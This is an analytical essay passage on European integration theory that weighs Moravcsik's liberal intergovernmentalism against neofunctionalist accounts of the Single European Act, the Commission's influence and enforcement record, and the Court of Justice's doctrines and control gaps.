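Moravcsik describes liberal intergovernmentalism as the "baseline" theory of European integration, which other scholars either confirm or use as a starting point. Jupille and Parsons tested this by examining the thousand most-cited works that refer to the 1993 article and the thousand most-cited that refer to the book. Only three of these works applied all three stages of the theory to evidence. All three were by Parsons, who rejected the theory's account of preferences. A fourth study, from an earlier survey of the literature, also mostly disagreed with the theory. Jupille and Parsons found no favourable test of the whole theory by anyone but Moravcsik.

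This does not show that the theory is false, and parts of it have held up better than the whole. Kleine and Pollack cite Daniel Naurin's review, which found that many scholars had disputed Moravcsik's conclusions about bargaining among governments but few had refuted them. Jupille and Parsons reply that the stages depend on one another. Governments with purely geopolitical aims would also bargain hard, so hard bargaining does not confirm that economic interests lay behind it. They are right, but their point is a reason to test the stages separately rather than to dismiss the evidence on bargaining.

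Jupille and Parsons also point to a passage in which Moravcsik imagines what economic interests alone would have produced. He thought the likely result was a free trade area covering most of Europe, with some common regulation and monetary cooperation. They object that this leaves out the farm policy, the euro and most of the supranational institutions, which are much of what a theory of European integration has to explain. Moravcsik regards the passage as a sign of balance, since he always said that ideology and geopolitics played some part. The passage suggests that economic interests better explain why European governments wanted to cooperate than why six of them built these particular institutions.

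In 2018 Moravcsik restated the theory more broadly. Preferences must still concern the issue at hand, but they no longer have to be economic, and in defence or migration they might not be. Small states can win concessions if they have little to gain from an agreement. Governments may misjudge the future and regret what they signed. These changes make the theory more realistic, but Jupille and Parsons make much the same complaint about it that Moravcsik once made about Haas, arguing that the changes also make it hard to distinguish from its rivals. In 1998, for example, Moravcsik treated unintended consequences as a main difference between his theory and historical institutionalism, but by 2019 he no longer thought that they counted against his theory.

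The restatement did include a testable prediction. Moravcsik expected that if Britain left the Union, it would leave mostly in name and keep similar policies. In effect, it would probably remain in the common market for goods. At the end of 2020, Great Britain left both the single market and the customs union, and only Northern Ireland continued to follow EU rules on goods. Moravcsik was right that the Union would dominate the negotiations because it needed a deal less, but he misjudged what the British government wanted, since it accepted new trade barriers that most British exporters had opposed.

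## The Single European Act and the 1992 market programme

In the Single European Act, twelve governments agreed to complete the common market by the end of 1992. The Act revived neofunctionalism about ten years after Haas had called his own theory obsolete.

Few people had expected such an agreement. Ballor, in *Market Making as Crisis Management*, describes a Community in which consumer prices rose by 12 per cent in 1980, growth averaged 0.6 per cent in 1981, and commentators wrote of "Eurosclerosis". Gaston Thorn, who led the Commission from 1981 to 1985, proposed about fifteen plans for the market. According to Jacques Delors, his French successor, they all failed because every government had to agree.

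### What the governments agreed

Members had abolished tariffs on one another's goods by 1968, but they kept their own product standards, sales taxes, border paperwork and habits of buying from national firms. Arthur Cockfield, the British commissioner for the internal market, drafted a White Paper of 279 measures to remove these physical, technical and fiscal barriers. CVCE's *Preparations for the Single European Act* records that the Commission sent it to governments on 14 June 1985 with a timetable ending on 31 December 1992. The largest group of measures concerned technical standards, and others dealt with public contracts, transport, banking and insurance.

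Governments had been trying to write common standards since the 1960s, but they passed only a handful of such laws a year. Cockfield relied more on mutual recognition, which lets firms sell a product throughout the Community if it is lawful in one member state, unless another state has a good reason, such as public health, to keep it out. Governments then need to agree only on essential safety requirements and can leave the details to standards bodies.

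The Act, which took effect in July 1987, allowed ministers to pass most of the programme by qualified majority. A law needed 54 of the 76 votes in the Council. The four largest states had ten votes each, so two of them together could not block a law. Taxation, the free movement of people and employees' rights still required unanimity.

The Act impressed few people at first. Ludlow, in *European Integration in the 1980s*, recalls that *The Economist* dismissed it and that Delors himself had doubts. Within a few years, almost everyone thought it had transformed the Community. Ludlow considers it inaccurate to credit majority voting with ending a deadlock that had lasted since 1966, but he thinks that it changed how ministers behaved. They came to expect meetings to produce laws, so they had more reason to offer proposals than to stonewall.

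### Foreign competition and Commission leadership

Sandholtz and Zysman (1989), in *1992*, begin their explanation with changes outside Europe. The United States was losing its economic lead and Japan was catching up, which made European leaders reconsider their own position. They had already tried to respond separately, by subsidising favoured national firms and spending more in recessions, but this had failed. Left-wing parties that might once have fought deregulation no longer had a convincing alternative.

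In Sandholtz and Zysman's account, these pressures did not dictate a single market, because leaders faced a new situation and could not foresee the results of different policies, let alone rank them. Somebody had to propose an answer and gather support for it. The Commission did this with the help of big business, including the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of company heads that the industry commissioner, Étienne Davignon, had encouraged. Delors and Cockfield then led governments toward a bargain.

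This account is only partly neofunctionalist, since it starts with changes in the world economy rather than problems caused by earlier integration. Sandholtz and Zysman criticised the older theory, but they thought the most important spillover was probably "the creation of a permanent advocate of more extensive integration". This advocate was the Commission, which had not existed in 1950. Other scholars returned to Haas more openly, among them Jeppe Tranholm-Mikkelsen, who argued in 1991 that neofunctionalism could explain part of the Community's new dynamism.

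### The French turn and the threat to Britain

Moravcsik's reply, *Negotiating the Single European Act* (1991), attributes the Act to a bargain among Britain, France and Germany. In his view, the bargain became possible because their economic policies had converged and because France and Germany threatened to go ahead without Britain.

France had moved furthest. President François Mitterrand took office in 1981 with a programme of nationalisation and higher spending, and the franc soon came under pressure. By March 1983 he had to choose between austerity and leaving the European Monetary System. The treasury advised, through the minister Laurent Fabius, that leaving would destroy confidence and eventually force just as much austerity, and Mitterrand decided to stay. The decline of the French Communists also made it easier for him to side with moderate Socialists. After that, France had less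 reason to resist the open market that Britain and Germany already favoured.

Britain was meanwhile holding up other business over its budget contribution. In the spring of 1984, French and German leaders talked of a "two-track" Europe in which willing members would integrate further without the others. Britain risked having to trade with a bloc whose rules it had not helped to write. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, settled the budget dispute that June and later accepted a new treaty. Moravcsik also stresses how little sovereignty the governments pooled. Apart from a few minor items such as research programmes, they limited majority voting to the market and excluded monetary policy, foreign policy and most social legislation.

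The convergence was less independent of the Community than this account suggests. In 1983 Mitterrand was deciding whether to stay in a European monetary arrangement. Pine also notes that, by Moravcsik's own account, Delors was one of four people who made the key decisions on French policy toward Europe. She asks whether national policies would have converged so clearly if the states had not already belonged to the Community. However, if the treasury was right that France faced austerity either way, France's commitment to Europe may have affected the timing of the change more than its content.

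The effect of the exclusion threat is also hard to assess. Bienek (2020), in *The United Kingdom in the European Community*, used British, French and German archives to follow the negotiations from June 1984. He finds that Thatcher signed mainly because she wanted a freer market and closer coordination of foreign policy, which she had proposed herself. If so, she wanted the market regardless of the threat, though the threat may have made her readier to accept a treaty to get it. Most of the talk of two tracks came before his account begins.

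### When business mobilised

| Year | Business | Governments and Community institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Some large firms work with the Kangaroo Group, members of the European Parliament who want to remove trade barriers | Britain presses for deregulation of services |
| 1983 | Company heads form the Round Table in April | France changes course in March; governments promise in June to complete the market |
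| 1984 | Wisse Dekker, the head of Philips, presents a plan for a single market by 1990 | Britain circulates a paper calling for a genuine common market; Delors finds support for one in every capital |
| 1985 | The Round Table meets the Commission in June to discuss obstacles to growth | The Commission issues the White Paper in June; governments negotiate the Act from September to December |

Some business leaders were active before the White Paper, but so were some governments. The dispute is about whether business support affected the outcome. Moravcsik, in *A New Statecraft?* (1999), maintains that just after the White Paper appeared, the Round Table discouraged the Commission from pursuing the 1992 programme and became an influential supporter only once governments had agreed. Ballor instead cites Cockfield's recollection that the idea of relaunching the Community had no stronger supporters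 than the leaders of European industry. Cockfield was not a neutral witness. Executives may also have wanted a larger market but doubted this particular programme.

Dekker's plan looks like better evidence of business influence, but it does not show who influenced whom. It called for simpler border formalities, common technical standards, aligned value-added taxes and open public contracts, all of which Cockfield later proposed, but Dekker had worked it out in close contact with Council and Commission officials. Davignon's part in the Round Table raises the same difficulty. Haas expected organised interests to put pressure on officials and governments, but Davignon was an official helping to organise those interests. This fits Sandholtz and Zysman's account of an alliance, but it makes business a less independent cause.

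### Who wanted majority voting

The proposal for majority voting had several sources. The German and Italian foreign ministers suggested weakening the national veto in 1981. In 1982 Thorn called for a new conference like the one at Messina, and in January 1985 Delors told the European Parliament that the unanimity rule had held back the market. Moravcsik argues that governments that seriously wanted to remove trade barriers had to change the rule, because otherwise any one of them could block a law to protect its own firms. Majority voting was the obvious replacement because the Treaty of Rome already used it for other subjects.

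The archives show that the decision to negotiate a treaty was much less orderly. When the leaders met in Milan in June 1985, Thatcher wanted to improve decision-making without changing the treaty, and on the first day most of the others opposed a conference or were reluctant to hold one. On the second day Bettino Craxi, the Italian prime minister and chair of the meeting, argued that the rules let them call a conference by majority vote. When Thatcher objected that nobody had consulted the European Parliament, Delors answered that everyone knew its views. Craxi took a vote, and Britain, Denmark and Greece were outvoted. Bienek thinks that Mitterrand and Helmut Kohl, the German chancellor, voted in favour because they had presented themselves as committed Europeans and would otherwise have lost credibility.

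Moravcsik had already accepted in 1991 that the governments in the majority did not seem to have planned this vote. The episode is hard to reconcile with any account in which France and Germany steered the whole process, and it means Delors played a small part in starting the negotiations. Still, Craxi was acting as a head of government, and Thatcher could have refused to sign the resulting treaty.

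### What the Commission asked for and what it got

Before he took office, Delors visited the national capitals with four ideas: a common defence, monetary union, institutional reform, and completion of the market. Only the last had every government's support. Thatcher then insisted that her nominee, Cockfield, take charge of it. Moravcsik concludes that governments set the agenda, and adds that Delors kept promoting monetary cooperation for nearly a year without success.

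Governments accepted the market programme but limited the powers that came with it. The White Paper included plans for a common system of value-added tax, but Thatcher kept taxation under unanimity at the final summit in December 1985. She also preserved national vetoes on the free movement of people and on labour law. The Act did mention monetary union, which annoyed her finance minister, Nigel Lawson, who thought it should be left out.

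Historians disagree more about the European Parliament's role. In 1984 it adopted a complete draft treaty inspired by the Italian federalist Altiero Spinelli. According to Moravcsik, governments ignored the draft and kept the Parliament out of the negotiations. Kaiser, in *Shaping European Union*, uses newly accessible archives to argue that the Parliament nevertheless pressed governments to accept deeper reform and give it more power. His study should be read with some caution because the Parliament's own research service published it. But the Act did give members of the Parliament more influence over market laws, and they may have helped to bring this about even though their draft failed.

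By 1999 Moravcsik treated the Act as an exception to his view that officials rarely influence such bargains, because in this case officials had produced detailed proposals close to the final agreement before governments did. Most of the ideas were old, and Cockfield had found many of them in the desk drawers of Commission staff. But plant health, customs forms, industrial standards and financial services belonged to different national ministries, and no minister had both the knowledge and the incentive to combine them. The Commission was able to combine them into a single programme, which governments could support more easily than hundreds of obscure measures.

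This is the most convincing explanation of what the Commission contributed, and it brings Moravcsik closer to Sandholtz and Zysman than he was in 1991. He still holds that the Commission only helped governments reach an agreement that suited them, without changing how they divided the gains. That division does seem to have followed national interests. British financial firms, for example, wanted access to foreign markets, and French food producers wanted fewer health restrictions on their exports. But if governments would not have assembled the programme themselves, the Commission affected how much they integrated, which is much of what the two theories are meant to explain.

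### Whether the Cassis ruling mattered

In 1979 the Court of Justice ruled that West Germany could not ban Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur, merely because it contained less alcohol than German law required. The Commission then used the ruling to promote mutual recognition as a general principle. Neofunctionalists and intergovernmentalists agree on these events but disagree about whether governments would have adopted the principle anyway.

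Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast suggested in 1993 that the Court had provided a "focal point", a solution parties can settle on because it stands out from the alternatives. Moravcsik replies that governments had no real alternatives left. They had failed for two decades to agree on common standards, and the existing rule, which let each country apply its own standards to imports and domestic goods alike, was easy to abuse. He thinks the ruling sped up the Commission's work by a few years at most.

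He also notes that governments had shown little interest in similar ideas before. He takes this to mean that they had to want free trade before they would accept mutual recognition, but it could equally mean that they took the idea seriously only after the Court had given it legal force. Nobody has produced evidence that clearly distinguishes between these explanations.

### Monetary union, borders and social policy

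Monetary union is the best evidence that the market programme created pressure for further integration. France, Italy and some other members restricted the movement of money abroad to help keep their exchange rates steady within the European Monetary System, and the single market required them to lift these restrictions. Without them, a country with a fixed exchange rate cannot keep its interest rates well below its neighbours' for long, because investors sell its currency to earn more elsewhere until it has to raise rates or devalue.

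In 1987 a committee under the Italian economist Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa warned that member states could not combine free movement of capital, fixed exchange rates and independent economic policies. Since they had chosen free movement of capital, they would have to give up one of the other two. Ludlow regards this as the intellectual case for monetary union. The warning came before governments appointed the committee that planned the currency.

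But governments could have let their currencies float. Britain took part in the single market for decades without adopting the euro, so the market did not strictly need a common currency. The pressure was strong only for governments that valued stable exchange rates, which is consistent with Lindberg's definition of spillover. *Negotiating the Single European Act* also mentions that West Germany had made freer movement of capital a condition of closer monetary cooperation, so removing capital controls was partly a move in a monetary negotiation. Governments still had to negotiate the currency at Maastricht.

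Open borders are weaker evidence of spillover. In June 1985, the same month as the White Paper, five governments signed the Schengen agreement to remove border checks, acting outside the Community. Their police forces were already cooperating before then. Ludlow thinks the market programme added to the pressure for common rules on crime and immigration, but it did not start the process.

According to *Solidarity* (Warlouzet 2026), social policy grew slowly until 1985 and peaked during Delors's ten years as Commission president. By the late 1980s people were calling it the "social flank to the internal market". Some of it required new bargains between governments. Greece had asked for large transfers to poorer countries during the negotiations but obtained only a general commitment to "economic and social cohesion". In 1988, after a separate budget dispute, governments agreed to double the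 regional and social funds.

The Act allowed majority voting on health and safety at work, and in 1993 ministers used this power to limit the average working week to 48 hours. Britain's opt-out from the social agreement at Maastricht did not cover the earlier Act. Britain challenged the law in the Court of Justice and largely lost.

Thatcher complained in retirement that others had abused the Act to bring in social legislation "by the back door". Bienek denies that anyone tricked her, since she knowingly accepted more majority voting to get the single market. That is a fair answer to the charge of deception, but it does not show that she foresaw how other governments would use the health and safety clause. By the time they did, Britain could not restore its veto unless all the others agreed.

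## The European Commission: driver of integration or redundant helper

The Commission can influence integration through its formal powers or through persuasion. Its main formal power is a near-monopoly on proposing laws. Governments and the European Parliament can ask for a law, but on most subjects they cannot vote on one until the Commission has drafted it. In treaty negotiations, governments can table their own texts and the Commission has no vote. There, its officials can act only as supranational entrepreneurs, who try to bring about agreements by suggesting ideas, mediating between governments and winning domestic support. Pollack (1999), in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, calls the two kinds of influence formal and informal agenda-setting.

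Haas and Lindberg thought that officials' everyday work also gave them informal influence over the major treaties. Moravcsik tested that claim in *A New Statecraft?*.

### Five negotiations compared

Moravcsik's null hypothesis was that governments do not need officials' help because they can find the necessary ideas and information themselves. He complained that earlier studies had picked successful negotiations in which officials were active and then credited the officials with the success.

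Moravcsik compared the five negotiations covered in his 1998 book. In each, he asked who had first proposed the main ideas, who had brokered the compromises and who had mobilised support. He credited officials only with what governments could not easily have done themselves. He also asked separately whether officials had helped governments find gains they would have missed and whether they had changed how governments divided those gains.

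| Negotiation | What officials tried | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Rome | Monnet promoted Euratom and privately urged leaders to drop the common market | German and Dutch politicians proposed the market; national leaders struck the compromises |
| Common agricultural policy | The Commission proposed low support prices and fairly open trade | France and Germany agreed on high prices and protection from imports |
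| European Monetary System | Roy Jenkins, the Commission president, proposed large transfers to poorer countries | Schmidt and Giscard d'Estaing negotiated in secret and ignored the transfers |
| Single European Act | The Commission and some members of the European Parliament assembled the market programme and courted large firms | Leaders settled the terms among themselves |
| Maastricht Treaty | Delors chaired the committee that planned the currency, then opposed Germany's conditions | Governments accepted nearly all of Germany's conditions |

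Moravcsik concluded that intervention by supranational officials was generally "late, redundant, futile, and sometimes even counterproductive", with the Single European Act as a partial exception. He thought that officials did not change who gained most in any of the five negotiations he studied.

Delors's work on the currency shows why Moravcsik distrusted accounts that judge influence by activity. Delors drafted much of his committee's report, and one associate said he wrote every phrase of it. But when Moravcsik interviewed members of the committee, including Delors, none could recall a significant proposal that Delors had made or blocked. In 1991, Delors helped organise a Dutch draft for a completely new treaty, but almost every government refused to discuss it.

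Moravcsik also tested whether personal talent explained officials' successes. If it did, Monnet, Hallstein and Delors should have kept succeeding, but each had a period of apparent success followed by a conspicuous failure. Jenkins, who had been a more prominent national politician than any other Commission president, claimed less than a quarter of the credit for the Franco-German monetary plan. This is good evidence that circumstances mattered more than talent, though a less able official might still have wasted a good opportunity.

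The findings on farming and money are the most convincing, because the Commission wanted something distinctive and did not get it. It is harder to prove that someone who got what they wanted was redundant. In 1955, for example, Monnet and Uri combined Euratom and the common market in a single proposal. Moravcsik answers that other people had already suggested all of Monnet's successful ideas, and that West Germany would not accept Euratom without the market. Governments would therefore probably have linked the two anyway, but this can't be confirmed because they never negotiated without the proposal.

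Missed opportunities are also hard to detect. Moravcsik judged that governments had missed few, because participants did not complain afterwards and later writers did not identify a better deal. But people seldom complain about missing an agreement that nobody had thought of.

### Why officials mattered in 1985

Most explanations of officials' influence assume officials have something governments lack, such as imagination, impartiality, legitimacy or expertise. Moravcsik found little support for any of these assumptions. If governments needed an impartial mediator, for instance, the Commission should have mattered most in disputes over farm prices, where one country's gain was often another's loss. But critical decisions on farming came from meetings between French and German leaders.

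He thinks officials can help when domestic interests are badly organised. Multinational firms stood to gain most from a single market, but they had to work through national business federations in which other firms outnumbered them. Many of the ministries responsible for removing trade barriers had close ties to the industries those barriers protected. The Commission could assemble a programme that no single ministry could, partly because it was small, had a general mandate and was less exposed to domestic lobbies. This advantage disappeared once governments and firms had organised themselves.

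This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single success. Moravcsik's evidence that the Commission overcame divisions between ministries is stronger than his evidence about business, because by his own account the Round Table's support came late.

Oran Young, an American scholar of international environmental agreements, argued in a published comment on the study that governments trying to get the most for themselves make threats and commitments that leave them stuck, and that a skilled leader can free them. He cited the length of some arms-control and trade talks. Moravcsik (1999), in *Theory and Method in the Study of International Negotiation*, replied that a government hiding its real position from its rivals has the same reason to hide it from a mediator. He also attributed most delays to domestic politics. For example, East–West talks on nuclear weapons moved slowly for years,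 then concluded almost at once after Mikhail Gorbachev changed what the Soviet Union wanted.

The reply about mediators is too strong. In *The Power of the Presidency* (2004), Jonas Tallberg showed that governments do confide in the country chairing the Council, in private meetings that negotiators call confessionals. The chair can then suggest a compromise that nobody would have risked proposing. This supports both Young's view that governments need mediators and Moravcsik's view that another government can do the job. Moravcsik accepted that bargaining might be unusually easy in the Community, because its members were stable democracies with capable civil services and forty years of practice.

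### What the right to propose laws adds

Moravcsik chose treaty negotiations because the Commission has no formal powers in them, which let him study persuasion alone. But this meant testing the Commission where it is weakest, so his results cannot show that it is redundant in general. *A New Statecraft?* acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would need modifying for everyday administration.

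Pollack (1995), in *Obedient Servant or Runaway Eurocracy*, asked whether the Commission serves governments or escapes their control. He argued that its power over legislation depends largely on the voting rules. Under the traditional rule, ministers could adopt many Commission proposals by qualified majority but amend them only unanimously.

Suppose seven governments are choosing how strict a pollution law should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ideal levels are 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and each prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal. There is no law at present, which counts as 0. Five votes are enough to pass a proposal, but amending it takes all seven. The Commission wants 70. If it proposes 59, the government at 30 will narrowly prefer the proposal to no law, because 59 is 29 points from its ideal and 0 is 30 points away. The four stricter governments will also vote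 in favour. Most governments would prefer a lower number, but those at 60 and 70 will block any reduction. If five governments could amend the proposal, the five least strict would bring it down to 50 or below.

The Commission's advantage depends on governments being unhappy with the existing law. If the law already stood at 40, only three governments would want it stricter and only three would want it looser, so no proposal could pass.

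The Commission can sometimes overcome governments' resistance by making the status quo less attractive. It first proposed a law on company mergers in 1973, and governments resisted for sixteen years. In 1987 a Court ruling suggested that the Commission could apply the treaty's general competition rules to some mergers without a new law. This left firms unsure which deals the Commission would challenge. With the Commission now able to threaten to act alone, governments adopted a merger regulation in 1989 that gave it control over large cross-border mergers.

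The Commission's formal agenda-setting power has weakened since then. The Maastricht Treaty introduced a procedure, now used for most laws, that lets the Parliament and the Council negotiate a joint text in the final stage. The Council can approve this text by qualified majority even if the Commission objects. The leaders in the European Council also increasingly tell the Commission what to propose. Kreppel therefore argues in *The Limitations of the Inside Track* that the Commission controls the agenda much less than its formal right suggests.

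### Fewer prosecutions of member states

The Commission also polices the laws that governments have adopted. It starts a case, called an infringement procedure, by sending the government a formal letter, and can then take it to the Court of Justice. Kelemen and Pavone (2022) found in *Where Have the Guardians Gone* that the Commission sent 1,952 such letters in 2004 but only 643 in 2018, a fall of 67 per cent. Referrals to the Court fell by 87 per cent, even though the Union gained thirteen members in this period and so had more governments that might break the law.

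Kelemen and Pavone interviewed 24 people, most of them current or former Commission insiders. They conclude that the Commission deliberately held back on prosecutions to keep governments' support for its legislative plans. José Manuel Barroso, who became president in 2004, found that prime ministers used summits to complain about cases against their countries. His staff took greater control of prosecutions. In 2008 the Commission introduced EU Pilot, a procedure that required talks with a government before most cases could begin. One former official said governments liked it because "they get off the hook", but many of the Commission's own lawyers opposed it.

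Better compliance could also explain the fall, but complaints from citizens and businesses reached record levels after 2004. The Commission says it has concentrated on serious breaches, but the Court did not assign more of the later cases to its larger panels, which hear the most important disputes. Hofmann argues that the Commission encouraged private parties to enforce European law through national courts instead. Kelemen and Pavone reply that private cases and Commission cases had risen together for decades.

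Their own explanation doesn't fit the timing well, because the decline began before EU Pilot existed. They treat the procedure as a symptom of a wider change under Barroso, which may be right but relies heavily on interviews, including some with lawyers who had lost influence. Waters (2023), in *The EU Commission*, argues instead that repeated crises limited the Commission's ability to enforce the law. Condinanzi, Alberti and Burelli (2022), in *The Watchdog is Still Watching*, question whether enforcement has loosened at all. Condinanzi coordinates the Italian office that tries to resolve such cases, so he knows the procedure well but from the defendant's side.

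Prosecutions have not returned to their old level. The Commission opened 552 cases in 2025 and referred 71 to the Court (Bonini, *In 2025, the EU launched 552 infringement procedures and referred 71 cases*, 2026). Referrals were about twice the low of 34 in 2016 but far below the 259 of 2004. In April 2026, in *Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025* (2026), the European Parliament criticised the Commission's reluctance to go to court and regretted that it had published no annual enforcement report for 2024, the first gap since 1983.

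In an October 2025 report, the European Commission defended cooperation as the fastest way to enforce the rules and said that it had resolved 95 per cent of cases before they reached the Court. This figure does not separate cases in which governments fully complied from those the Commission dropped. But litigation is also slow. According to Commission figures for December 2025, governments took an average of 64 months to comply with Court rulings in single-market cases, twice as long as five years earlier.

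If Kelemen and Pavone are right, governments reduced the Commission's use of a power without taking the power away. This is close to Lisa Martin's argument that officials anticipate governments' reactions. But Barroso was also protecting one of the Commission's own aims, getting its laws passed.

### Von der Leyen's Commission

Ursula von der Leyen has led the Commission since 2019 and looks much more powerful than Barroso did. In *One year of von der Leyen II*, Maurice (2025) ranks her among the strongest presidents in the Commission's history. Part of her power is over her fellow commissioners. In *Presidential Authority and Presidentialism in the European Commission*, Kassim traces the growth of the president's authority to the fall of Jacques Santer's Commission in 1999. But a president can dominate the other commissioners without gaining influence over governments.

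The pandemic is the best case for von der Leyen's influence over governments. The Commission had few powers in health, but according to the Brussels research institute CEPS (2025), she found a role for it there, and weak leadership in Berlin and Paris helped her during her first term. Yet France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands had already begun buying vaccines together in 2020 before the Commission took over for all the members. The larger states could have continued without the Commission but chose to use it, partly because smaller countries feared being left behind.

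Her change of policy since then also suggests that governments set the limits. In her first term she made climate policy her personal cause, but CEPS describes her second as a "rollback phase" in which the Union is delaying or weakening some of the earlier climate laws. The main focus is now competitiveness, as the European Parliament's research service reported in March (EPRS, 2026). The president is the same, so her own convictions can hardly explain the change. Governments had moved in this direction, but so had the Parliament after the 2024 elections, and the Commission needs both to pass laws.

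By September 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service had counted 423 initiatives that the Commission had announced, including 159 left over from earlier terms. These totals measure the Commission's activity, which Moravcsik rightly refused to treat as influence. A policy that the Commission carried through after most governments had opposed it would be stronger evidence of influence.

Von der Leyen often takes foreign policy positions that governments have not approved, according to an opinion article in The Irish Times (2026). But formal decisions still require governments' consent, usually from all of them, so her statements commit them to little. Governments also still control defence policy, according to *Who calls the shots*, a study by the Swedish institute SIEPS, although the Commission has gained a role in funding and organising arms production. CEPS expects the Commission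 to find it harder to expand its powers in defence than in health, because defence is more central to national sovereignty and because governments are increasingly working with Britain and other non-members outside the Union's institutions.

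## The Court of Justice and the limits of member-state control

The Court of Justice has less reason than the Commission to avoid offending governments, because it has no legislative proposals that need their approval. Its judges vote in secret and publish no dissents, so a government cannot tell which of them ruled against it. By the mid-1960s the Court had turned the Treaty of Rome into law that private parties could use against their own governments, although several governments had argued against this in court.

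### A chemical import and an unpaid electricity bill

In 1960 the Dutch transport firm Van Gend en Loos imported a chemical from West Germany. Dutch customs charged 8 per cent duty instead of the earlier 3 per cent, because the product now fell into a different tariff category. The Treaty of Rome forbade members to raise duties on one another's goods, so the firm sued. A Dutch tribunal asked the Court of Justice whether a private company could rely on this rule. The Dutch, Belgian and German governments argued that it could not, because the treaty bound states to one another and only the Commission or another government could complain of a breach.

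The Court disagreed in February 1963. It called the Community "a new legal order of international law" that gave rights to individuals as well as to states. Lawyers call this principle direct effect. If a treaty provision is clear and unconditional, people can invoke it before their national judges.

Direct effect would have meant little if a parliament could cancel it with a new law. In 1962 Italy nationalised its electricity companies. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer who had owned shares in one of them, refused to pay a bill of less than 2,000 lire to the new state company, ENEL. Italy's constitutional court held in 1964 that a later Italian law took precedence over the treaty. A few months later the Court of Justice held the opposite, a principle known as supremacy, reasoning that Community law could not work if each parliament could exempt itself. The ruling gave Costa little help against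 the nationalisation itself, so the Italian government had almost nothing to disobey, even if it disliked the doctrine.

Both cases reached the Court by preliminary reference. A national judge who is unsure what European law means can pause a case and send the Court a question, and a court of last resort normally has to. The Court interprets the law, and the national judge then applies the answer. This made rulings much harder to ignore, because a government that ignores a preliminary ruling has to defy its own courts. Until 1993, governments that lost cases against the Commission and did not comply faced no fine. Preliminary references also gave ordinary judges the power to set aside national laws, which many of them had never had. The Court received one reference in 1961 and 251 in 1995.

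The Cassis de Dijon case also began with a private complaint, from the German retailer Rewe. The German government argued, among other things, that weak spirits would accustom people to alcohol more easily than strong ones. By rejecting this argument, the Court allowed importers to challenge a whole class of national product rules.

Not all national judges cooperated. France's highest administrative court did not accept until 1989 that European law takes precedence over later French laws. Germany's constitutional court has claimed since 1974 that it may check European law against German basic rights, and in 2020 it refused to follow a Court of Justice ruling.

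### How governments lose control

In the 1996 version of his argument, Pierson gave four reasons why a control gap opens between what governments want and what an institution does.

One limit on member-state control is that the institutions are partly autonomous. Governments delegate because they want their bargain to last, even if their successors would rather break it. But an institution strong enough to bind those successors can also bind the governments that created it. Pierson quotes the American political scientist Terry Moe, who observed that politicians can often shut out their opponents only "by shutting themselves out too".

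Politicians also have short time horizons. David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, reportedly refused to consider a pension reform because he would not waste political capital on what would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Pierson thinks heads of government are similarly short-sighted about sovereignty.

Even far-sighted governments would face unanticipated consequences. Community law ran from farm prices to car emissions, and ministers had neither the time nor the expertise to follow all of it. Pierson points to the founders of the Canadian federation, who wanted a strong central government but left the provinces some tasks that seemed trivial. Those tasks became very important once governments began to run welfare states, and Canada is now less centralised than the United States.

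Finally, governments' preferences change, often because voters elect a new government. The new government inherits the *acquis communautaire*, the existing body of European law. It may negotiate an exemption from the next treaty, but it cannot discard what its predecessors accepted.

A government that notices a gap faces three obstacles to closing it. First, the institutions resist, and the Court will interpret whatever text governments adopt to restrain it. Second, governments must agree unanimously to change the treaties, whereas a committee of the US Congress can act against a wayward agency by simple majority. Third, people have made investments and plans under the existing rules, which makes reversing them expensive. Governments that want to weaken the Court in one field also have to consider whether they would damage the single market, which depends on the same Court.

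This argument shows that governments can lose control, but not how often they do. Pierson acknowledges that testing it would require more precise claims about when politicians are short-sighted and when surprises are likely.

### Equal pay and other surprises

Pierson applied his theory to social policy because intergovernmentalism should explain that area well. Governments guard their welfare states closely, and the treaties gave the Community few powers over them.

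Equal pay is his best example. During the negotiations for the Treaty of Rome, France wanted members to harmonise their social policies and Germany did not. Germany largely won, and France received Article 119, which required equal pay for men and women, as a face-saving concession. Alan Milward and Moravcsik have both documented that governments expected nothing from the article, and they were right for almost two decades.

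As women's movements grew in the 1970s, ministers wanted an easy way to respond. They passed directives on equal pay, equal treatment at work and social security. Directives are European laws that each country has to put into national law. Meanwhile Gabrielle Defrenne, a Belgian flight attendant, had sued the airline Sabena for paying her less than male colleagues who did the same work. Britain and Ireland warned the Court about the cost of ruling in her favour. The Court nevertheless held in 1976 that Article 119 had direct effect, though it limited claims for past pay to people who had already started proceedings.

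Further rulings forced governments to rewrite social security law and employers to change their practices. An Irish parliamentary committee concluded in 1984 that Community membership had brought women maternity leave, protection against dismissal for pregnancy and an end to the rule that they had to give up their jobs when they married. It thought working women had probably gained more from membership than any group except farmers.

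All four sources of control gaps appear in this case. The founders wanted a quick settlement, nobody foresaw the use of Article 119, the Court acted on its own account, and the more conservative governments of the 1980s disliked what they had inherited. However, ministers passed the directives themselves. National officials repeatedly told the political scientist Catherine Hoskyns in interviews that the negotiators had no idea how much force the directives would have. Their accounts are useful evidence, but officials who regret a law have a motive to say that nobody foresaw its effects.

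The other cases are more mixed. After the Single European Act, ministers adopted workplace safety standards that were often stricter than any member's existing ones. A common market may need common rules for products, but it does not obviously need them for how factories operate. Pierson relies on research by Volker Eichener, who found that the Commission and expert committees wrote the rules while governments supervised loosely. The poorer southern states had the most to lose but too few specialists to follow the work. They still had votes in the Council, and an intergovernmentalist could suggest that larger regional funds compensated them, but that would require evidence that governments made such a trade.

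By 1994 the Court had made more than 300 decisions on coordinating national social security systems for migrant workers. As a result, governments generally could not reserve benefits for their own citizens or insist that people spend them within the country. In the 1980s Germany dropped plans for a minimum pension partly because people who had worked there could have taken it abroad. Governments resisted, and agreed unanimously to let member states stop a somewhat wider range of benefits from being taken abroad.

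Pierson also examined the social agreement that eleven governments made without Britain at Maastricht. They had drafted an ambitious text as a bargaining position, expecting Britain to water it down. When John Major, the British prime minister, rejected even a weakened version, they hurriedly adopted something close to the ambitious one. Major's refusal pleased his party, but Pierson pointed out that a single Labour victory would bring Britain into the agreement and that later governments would find it very hard to leave. Labour won in 1997 and signed up within weeks. The Conservatives returned to power in 2010 and did not escape those obligations until Britain left the Union.

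### Monitoring, overriding and punishing

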